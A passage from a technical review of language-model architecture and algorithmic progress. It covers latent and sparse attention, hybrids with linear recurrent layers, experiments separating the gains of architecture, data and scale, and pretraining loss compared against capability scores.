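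DeepSeek-V2 uses a different method, multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short vector with a learned projection. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size of that vector as 576 numbers per layer. With 60 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 60 × 576 × 2 = 69,120 bytes per token. The calculation doesn't count keys and values separately or multiply by the number of heads, because one vector serves for both keys and values in every head.

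*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3's key-value cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1's largest model and 327 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. DeepSeek's engineers designed the model together with its use of hardware. Latent attention saves memory, and the mixture of experts saves arithmetic. The engineers did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of 16-bit ones, and added a module that predicts more than one token ahead. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers are slower than those inside one.

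### Sparse attention

With full attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of comparing its tokens, even with a smaller cache. Sparse attention reduces this work by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones.

Early versions of sparse attention used fixed patterns. In GPT-3, some layers attended only to nearby tokens, and Olmo 3's 4,096-token windows work similarly. In DeepSeek's newer method, a small component called an indexer learns to score the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the highest-scoring ones. A token skipped at one step can still be selected at the next. Moonshot switched to this method between July and November 2026. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro replaces the full attention in K3's 24 remaining attention layers with a version that selects up to 2,048 positions for each query.

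DeepSeek-V4 combines selection with compression, using two kinds of attention described in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026). One merges each short run of tokens into a single cache entry and then selects among the entries. The other merges much longer runs and reads all the resulting entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. For a text of a million tokens, a layer of the second kind reads about 7,800 entries. The indexer that selects entries still has to scan every candidate, so computation still grows with the length of the text, but much more slowly.

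*DeepSeek-V4* also lists new connections between layers and a different optimizer, Muon, among its changes from V3, while the mixture of experts stayed nearly the same. By September DeepSeek had redesigned its smaller model again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers, split into an encoder and a decoder. It uses a second version of compressed sparse attention in all but the first two encoder layers.

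### Hybrids with recurrent layers

The most radical change is a partial return to recurrence, which the Transformer had replaced with attention. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM have a fixed-size memory, but they were slow to train because each step had to wait for the previous one. Newer recurrent layers use linear updates, which chips can compute for many tokens in parallel.

Gated DeltaNet is one of the most widely used. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a version in which each head keeps a matrix S as its memory and updates it with every token:

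S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here k is the token's key, scaled to length 1, v is its value, and I is the identity matrix. α, between 0 and 1, makes old content fade. The bracket removes some of what the memory already held under this key, and the last term writes the new value. With β at one half, the old entry disappears completely, and a later query equal to k returns exactly v. Moonshot's variant, Kimi Delta Attention, has a separate fading factor for each row of the memory matrix, so a head can forget some things and keep others.

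Each head in Kimi K3 keeps a memory of fixed size, one 128 × 128 matrix of 16,384 numbers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary attention head of the same size stores 256 numbers per token, so it would pass that total after 64 tokens. Merrill and colleagues compare the memory that whole layers need at 32,000 tokens. Full attention needs 512 mebibytes, grouped-query attention 128, grouped-query attention with a sliding window 16, and Gated DeltaNet about 1.

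Linear-attention layers have a fixed-size memory, so they are poor at retrieving an exact name or number from far back in the text. Developers therefore keep some full-attention layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covers 72 models, half with 340 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and half with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion. Raising the proportion of full attention markedly improved recall but hardly changed general language modelling. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer. Qwen3.5 has three and Kimi K3 just under three, while Ant Group's Ling 2.5 has seven and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS about eight.

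### Controlled comparisons

The best public test of a hybrid against an attention-only model is probably the Allen Institute's. Merrill and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, replaced the sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet, and trained the resulting model on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer, though other results were more mixed.

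| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Code, after mid-training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Mathematics, after mid-training | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Science and technology questions, after mid-training | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Retrieval from 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| MMLU, after preference training | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition, after preference training | 20.4 | 10.2 |

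The retrieval result overstates the effect of the recurrent layers, because the team also changed how it extended the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's extension method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new method accounts for more than half of the 14-point gain. The two models also differ slightly in size and settings. Olmo 3 already used windowed attention in most layers, so the comparison is between two efficient designs rather than with the 2017 Transformer.

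The drop in competition mathematics is harder to interpret. Merrill and colleagues reused post-training data that had suited Olmo 3, and suspect that data made for the hybrid would help. Their software also let small rounding errors build up in the recurrent memory, and the settings that prevented this slowed generation, although later fixes recovered much of the speed.

Moonshot's own comparison favoured hybrids more clearly. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with a model that used latent attention in every layer and was trained with an identical recipe. The hybrid did better on every task tested, including after reinforcement learning. It needed up to 75% less cache, as expected when three layers in four store no keys or values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.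 Merrill and colleagues list about 6 trillion training tokens for the released version. Moonshot had invented the method it was testing, which is some reason for caution, but it later relied on the result when building a far larger model.

MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, returned to full attention. Its M1 model had seven linear attention layers for each full attention layer, but M2 used full attention throughout. According to Yin, the company's head of pretraining said that linear attention did worse at long reasoning and multi-step tasks, and that the usual tests were bad at detecting this. Olmo Hybrid's results after post-training fit that description. MiniMax also lacked supporting software, such as a way to reuse the stored state when many requests begin with the same text. Moonshot wrote that software itself, and Kimi (2026), the K3 release announcement, credits it with helping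 keep the model's price competitive.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve certain problems related to running code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that when the task is to chain functions together, adding even an exponentially larger number of linear-attention layers to a few full-attention layers helps little. These results are compatible because the tasks differ, and nobody knows how much ordinary text resembles either task.

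The evidence for sparse attention comes from weaker comparisons. DeepSeek changed the attention, the connections between layers and the optimizer together in V4, so comparing V4 with V3 doesn't show how sparse attention affected quality. The savings in memory and arithmetic, however, follow from the design.

### Architecture as a systems choice

Yin argues that laboratories now choose architecture much as they choose chips and cooling, and that it rarely distinguishes one laboratory from another. The flagship models of early 2026 handled long texts in at least three ways, with linear hybrids, sparse attention or full attention, yet all three kinds were mixed together on the main leaderboards. The large jumps in capability, such as those of OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1, came from changes in training. Rodriguez (2026), in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*, makes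 a similar observation about release notes, where the Transformer remains and the headline improvements are in data, reinforcement learning and tools.

Design ideas also spread quickly. Zhipu's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's latent attention and sparse attention, and Moonshot has adopted both. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that laboratories with more computing power and those with less borrow from each other, so borrowing does little to close a tenfold gap in compute.

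Yandex's experiment offers more direct support. Its engineers trained four versions of their model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one group of changes at a time. The average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with new data, to 68.6 with a new architecture and to 69.1 with new training settings. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* started from Qwen3-Next, already a hybrid with a mixture of experts, so the baseline included most of the architectural change since 2017. The architecture gain measures only the step from one recent design to the next.

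The leaderboard argument has a similar weakness. If every laboratory adopts a mixture of experts, the design won't explain any of the differences between their models, however much it improved them all. Leaderboards also compare models with different data and compute, so a good design could be making up for a smaller budget. Yin concedes that closed laboratories don't publish their architectures, so the belief that their models are conventional is an assumption, though it is common and fits the models' prices and speeds.

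Yin attributes efficiency to architecture and capability to training. The two are hard to separate when a laboratory does a lot of reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate enormous amounts of text, and a laboratory could use the GPU-hours saved by a more efficient architecture for more training. Merrill and colleagues projected that generating 32,000-token attempts for one such run would take 73,800 GPU-hours with Olmo 3 and 44,200 with the hybrid, or 58,900 with the slower, numerically safe settings.

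### Sutskever's case for a return to research

The other reading is that design research continues out of public view and may become decisive again. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made the best-known version of this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said companies had liked scaling as a low-risk investment, because more data and compute would reliably give a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

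Sutskever considers the central problem to be that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without a checker to reward each correct move. People also learn mathematics and coding well, though evolution can hardly have prepared them for either, so Sutskever infers that human learning uses some better general principle. He says he has ideas about this principle but would not describe them, because companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely.

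This argument is about learning, and a better learning method might leave the network's layers much as they are, so not every new attention design is evidence for it. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

Evidence that closed laboratories are making important design discoveries is necessarily thin. Open laboratories provide some indirect evidence, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both changed their attention designs again within months. *Kimi K3* reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, though this gain comes from new architecture, training methods and data combined. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still found sizeable compute savings in something as basic as the connections between layers. It would be surprising if richer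 laboratories had looked for such improvements and found none. However, Epoch AI suggests that they may prefer proven methods, because a failed experiment costs more in a larger run.

Sutskever's position also supports his company's business case. SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, and its strategy depends on ideas mattering more than having the largest budget. He pointed out that the Transformer's inventors used at most 64 GPUs of the 2017 era for any one experiment. Patel objected that the design became important only because others later validated it with increasing compute, and asked how SSI would tell the next Transformer from a brittle idea. Sutskever replied that rivals spend much of their compute on serving customers, and that proving a new idea does not require the largest scale.

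Olmo Hybrid partly supports both of them. Merrill and colleagues predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.3%, using models with at most about 1 billion parameters. But those small models did not reveal its weakness in competition mathematics, which appeared only after the team had trained and post-trained the full model.

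## Experiments that separate the gains of architecture, data and scale

Gundlach and colleagues write compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If an old method reaches a given loss with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C).

A constant gain needs only one cheap experiment. If a method is worth 2 at 10^15 FLOP and still worth 2 at 10^25, a test on a tiny model is enough. A scale-dependent improvement has a different value at every size. Suppose the old method's loss, above the floor that no model can beat, is a × C^(−α), and the new method's is b × C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives:

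f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with C as long as both formulas hold. A single invention from 2017 can then look like a series of new ones, because its gain grows each time laboratories buy more chips.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of efficiency gains comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard text datasets. They then fitted a scaling law in which a model's parameters and data become more effective every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

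Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and said they saw no gain that large in their data. The uncertainty also compounds over those nine years, so the gain ranges from about 190-fold with a halving time of 14.3 months to about 17 million-fold with one of 4.5 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports a still wider 90% confidence interval for the halving time, 2 to 22 months.

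The method also assumes that every laboratory has equally good techniques at any one time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best techniques, the fit could give the wrong growth rate. Ho, writing later for Epoch AI, called this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues attributed most progress to scale despite a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, because training compute had grown about a million-fold. They credited 60 to 95% of the improvement to more compute and data and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share includes gains from better data, because their fit cannot separate the effects of model design and data quality on how much a model learns from each token. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46.

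### Looking for the gain on small models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one modern component at a time for an older one.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
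| Rotary position encoding | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original schedule | under 1.05 |

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate ones. Multiplying the separate results predicted that a modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with four components reverted to an early style, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted figure was 21.7 times and the measured one was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in its original car, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

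These combined figures depend somewhat on whether they are taken from fitted or individual training curves. Individual curves give 2.7 and 5.9 instead of 1.33 and 7.9. Either way, the total is a tiny fraction of 22,000. Including rough estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers brings the total to about 76.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, and the gap widened with compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at reaching 4.4. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The switch away from LSTMs therefore made loss fall much faster as compute grew, while the improvements after 2017 mostly cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a roughly constant factor.

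Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, gives the following reconstruction.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A factor of about 6.5 in the original estimate is still unexplained, and the researchers suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could account for it. Epoch AI quotes a total above 20,000, which comes from an earlier version of the study that extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP.

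The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and used about 10^17 FLOP by the six-operations rule, so the extrapolation to the 2023 figure spans a roughly 130,000-fold increase in compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even with the curve pinned to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent far less time tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better settings might reduce the Transformer's advantage. But the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which may have hidden some of that advantage on longer text.

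The finding that two changes produced most of the reconstructed gain is more robust than the figure of 3,360, because it held when the researchers varied the exponents. But it covers only the changes they counted. They trained every model on the same web text, so their experiments could not detect a gain from better data.

### Which run to hold fixed

When a gain depends on scale, its size also depends on which model's compute budget is fixed. The same pair of rounded fits from Gundlach and colleagues gives two different figures for a budget of 10^22 FLOP. An early-style Transformer would need about 220 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with that budget, while an LSTM would need about 1,300 times more compute to match an early-style Transformer trained with it.

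The same problem affects a laboratory that compares its models from one year to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the efficiency gain is about 3.3 times. But if the company runs its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The first figure includes some benefit from the larger budget.

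The choice of baseline matters even more over several years. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. A claim that algorithms improve several-fold a year therefore means little without a named baseline and a compute budget.

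### What Chinchilla scaling was worth

Chinchilla scaling changed how builders divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value from published formulas instead of training models. They took the Chinchilla law as correct:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The researchers then calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's older rule.

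With 10^22 FLOP of training compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, for which the Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 2.23. The best split under the Chinchilla law is about 5.2 billion parameters and 323 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.14. Under that law, the best split could reach a loss of 2.23 with about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, a reduction in compute by a factor of about 3.4.

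The gain is about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP but reaches about 7-fold at 10^23. That helps explain why nobody corrected the error until 2022, since it made little difference in small runs and finding it took a set of expensive ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the gain at 2- to 4-fold for the large models of its time, which Epoch AI's summary of the paper equates to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress.

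The calculation assumes that laboratories followed Kaplan's rule, but OpenAI does not seem to have followed it closely. For GPT-3's compute budget, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule calls for about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so it had already avoided part of the mistake.

### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

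Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, one 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and attribute more of the progress since 2017 to architecture.

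By contrast, the gains from new optimizers, the rules for adjusting parameters after each training step, shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Developers of new optimizers had often reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW. When every optimizer was carefully tuned, including AdamW, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

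Data filtering may also lose value as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes over the data. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

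Filtering can still help today. A filtered collection is smaller, so a long training run has to repeat it more often, and each repetition is less useful than the last. Unfiltered Common Crawl is so large that this problem arises much later. Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text might become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP for a pool of 240 trillion tokens. Llama 3's largest model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26,000 times less. Forethought suggests that filtering may give few or limited gains at the frontier, but under this projection it could keep helping through a large increase in training compute.

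### Model recipes crossed with data

Patel and Han measured model and data improvements in one experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public data corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and covered the architecture, optimizer, initialisation and learning-rate schedule. The corpora began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and ended with UltraFineWeb, web text that a trained classifier picked as useful.

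They trained new models on combinations of the two, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every model used the same tokenizer and sequence length. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because each corpus has its own kind of text and comparing losses would have been unfair.

Patel and Han found that, at 10^19 FLOP, six years of data improvements gave a 12.0-fold gain and six years of model improvements gave a 3.7-fold gain. They also measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were independent, the joint gain would be about 44-fold.

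So about two thirds of the expected 44-fold is missing, and the way to share out the remaining 15-fold depends on the order.

| Order of crediting | Data | Models | Data's share, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Models first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |

Averaging the two orders attributes about 72% of the gain to data. Data contributes the most in every version, but the claim that it mattered three times as much holds only if each gain is measured alone. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with their ablations.

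Patel and Han described the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But when two effects add in benchmark points, the compute savings from each don't necessarily multiply. One possible reason for the shortfall is that very small models score close to chance. Even excellent data and an excellent recipe can't get a model to the 2019 score with almost no compute.

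The experiment has other weaknesses. Patel and Han trained only one model for each cell of the full grid and mainly tuned the learning rate. Some results were also the reverse of what might be expected. The Pile, a later corpus with more medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think those sources were little help on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A benchmark on patents or code might have ranked the corpora differently.

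### Why the two studies seem to clash

Gundlach and colleagues found that architecture contributed most to the gains, while Patel and Han found that data did. Most of the disagreement comes from what each pair of comparisons left out.

Gundlach and colleagues begin with LSTMs, so their total includes the switch to the Transformer, whereas Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Both studies found modest gains from model changes after that switch, 1.33-fold in one and 3.7-fold in the other.

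The measures differ too. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web corpus and measured loss on it. Replacing web pages with textbooks might make a model better at answering science questions but no better, or even worse, at predicting web pages. That change would raise scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores also rise when the training data happens to resemble the benchmark, which is a reason not to treat the whole 12-fold gain as a general improvement.

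Both experiments were small by the standards of large laboratories, and the gain from data could be larger or smaller at greater scale. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so filtering may help them more than it helps large models, as Patel and Han acknowledged. But at 10^19 FLOP, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was big enough. A run a thousand times larger would have needed more text than OpenWebText contains, and the size of the newer corpora would have begun to matter.

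The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on more data, and that data was much closer to the tasks that people test. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth, and expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge also proposed testing each combination of old and new recipes with old and new data, and strongly expected the data to make the bigger difference.

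Patel and Han's results support that bet. The Qwen3 example is weaker evidence, because training a model of the same size on more data also takes more compute. Epoch AI gives the argument considerable weight, but notes that some estimates still find very fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the outputs of stronger models.

### A test with larger models

Some evidence from larger runs also favours data. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens. Training each of the largest took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's top compute budget, and cost roughly $100,000.

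The main architectural change was the Canon layer, which adds to each token a weighted sum of its own values and those of the three tokens before it. Earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens showed hardly any detectable benefit, though random variation between runs may have hidden one. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a Transformer with Canon layers and a matching change to its position encoding reached the same score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, with about 30% fewer tokens, which is a gain in data efficiency of about 1.4 times.

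The new design raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 13 benchmarks from 66.9 to 67.7. For comparison, Allen-Zhu cites experiments by Nvidia with the same model size and number of tokens. Models trained on Nemotron-CC, a corpus partly rewritten by language models, averaged 3 points higher than those trained on one rival corpus and 7 points higher than those trained on another. The averages cover different sets of benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of corpus seems to have mattered several times as much as this architectural change.

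Tuning also affected scores. Allen-Zhu's plain Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's with the same data and budget. That difference is almost as large as the smaller of the two data gains, and a researcher who compared the models carelessly could easily have credited it to a new layer.

Benchmark averages also failed to show a serious weakness in models built only from linear recurrent layers. These models matched or beat Transformers on the 13 benchmarks, but they were unreliable when Allen-Zhu gave them a few birth years mixed with 500 unrelated tokens and asked for one of the years. Each did worse than Transformers of the same size. Patel and Han's easy questions would probably not show an architectural gain in this kind of recall either.

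### Byrnes's breakdown

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, divides progress into more categories. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have produced less than a 10-fold efficiency gain beyond the Transformer itself. The other categories are techniques for handling long text, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that do not fit an efficiency measure.

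As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes splits the 600-fold fall in cost into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific optimisation and 8-fold from better data. These numbers are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, so they show only that the breakdown is possible. Byrnes credits data with a larger gain than learning methods, which agrees with the result of Patel and Han's experiment.

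The reply *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six of more than 40 innovations. Its list includes many from DeepSeek and Moonshot, such as latent attention and the Muon optimizer, and it estimates Muon's gain at about 2-fold. One of Gundlach's co-authors answered that the study deliberately stops in the first half of 2023. The Muon estimate also looks high compared with Ma's results, in which the fastest optimizers, including Muon, were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters.

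The reply also cites Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched the score of two public model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark while using about a tenth of their compute. No technique in the Gopher paper obviously explains this. Byrnes suspects that the data made the difference, because Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Neither side can show that it is right without an experiment that swaps the datasets.

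### Research that makes larger runs possible

Patel and Han's 3.7-fold figure leaves out what they considered the main contribution of model research, which was making larger runs workable. Gundlach and colleagues note that several changes with small efficiency gains made training much more stable, and that their measure does not capture splitting a model across chips.

According to the reply to Byrnes, Nvidia's Megatron software used 30% of a single GPU's theoretical speed in 2019, and Meta reached about 39% with Llama 4 on 32,000 GPUs in 2025. Communication between chips gets harder as a cluster grows, so even a nearly flat percentage can reflect years of engineering. Byrnes accepts this but warns against counting the gains from that engineering twice. If a laboratory buys more chips and its utilization drops from 60% to 40% of their theoretical speed, then recovers to 60%, an outsider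 already counts the whole benefit as extra compute.

Research plausibly made scale possible, but nobody has tested this directly. A proper test would train a model with a 2019 recipe and a 2025 budget to see whether it failed, which would be expensive. So far there are only hints from small runs. Patel and Han's version of GPT-3 had sudden jumps in its gradients on one corpus, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent and large batches.

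These experiments also don't cover the most recent changes. Patel and Han's recipes end in 2025, before the acceleration in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed.

None of the experiments measures post-training. Allen-Zhu left it out because differences in post-training data would have obscured the effect of the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as 10 times more pretraining compute, though reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. If that is roughly right, one change in post-training did almost as much as six years of data improvements in Patel and Han's experiment. Forethought suspects that the benefit of reinforcement learning also grows with scale, because a weak model rarely succeeds at a task and so gets few rewards to learn from. But nobody has published a curve showing how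 this benefit changes with compute, like the one for LSTMs and Transformers.

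## Records of pretraining loss and capability across released models

Comparing the pretraining loss and capability of released models gives a rough estimate of how much post-training contributed. Pretraining loss depends only on the base model, so if two models have the same loss and one is far more capable, the difference arose after pretraining. If loss falls as capability rises, better pretraining probably explains some of the gain.

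"After pretraining" combines fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the tools a model can use, and how much text it generates before it answers. The method also assumes that loss is a fair summary of a base model, but two base models could predict computer code equally well and still perform very differently on chemistry.

### GPT-4o and o3

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on November 22, 2026. Twelve days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared some of them with capability scores. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures.

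| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index built from mathematics tests. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

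1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit the observed answers, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On that scale, Epoch AI puts o3 at 147, 22 points above GPT-4o. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic also uses internal benchmarks, so its scores differ a little from the public ones.

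Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o helps show how little the 0.002 difference in loss matters. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher. Even if all 10 points came from better pretraining, a drop of 0.002 would add only about 0.7 points at the same rate. What happened after pretraining would then have to account for about 21 of the 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

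The nearly equal losses also fit an outside guess, in AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, that OpenAI made its reasoning models by training existing base models further. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller gain. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The comparison has two limits. First, o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, so some of the gain comes from using more compute per answer. Second, post-training needs a good base model. Pachocki argues that AI methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining, and the OctoThinker experiment with Qwen and Llama models gives that view some support. OpenAI's later training added about 21 points to a base like GPT-4o's, but it might have added far fewer to GPT-3.5's.

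### The speed-up of 2024

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 was part of a wider acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It also finds a 40% acceleration, beginning in October 2024, in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, between the two estimated dates, so the accelerations coincide only roughly with the arrival of reasoning models.

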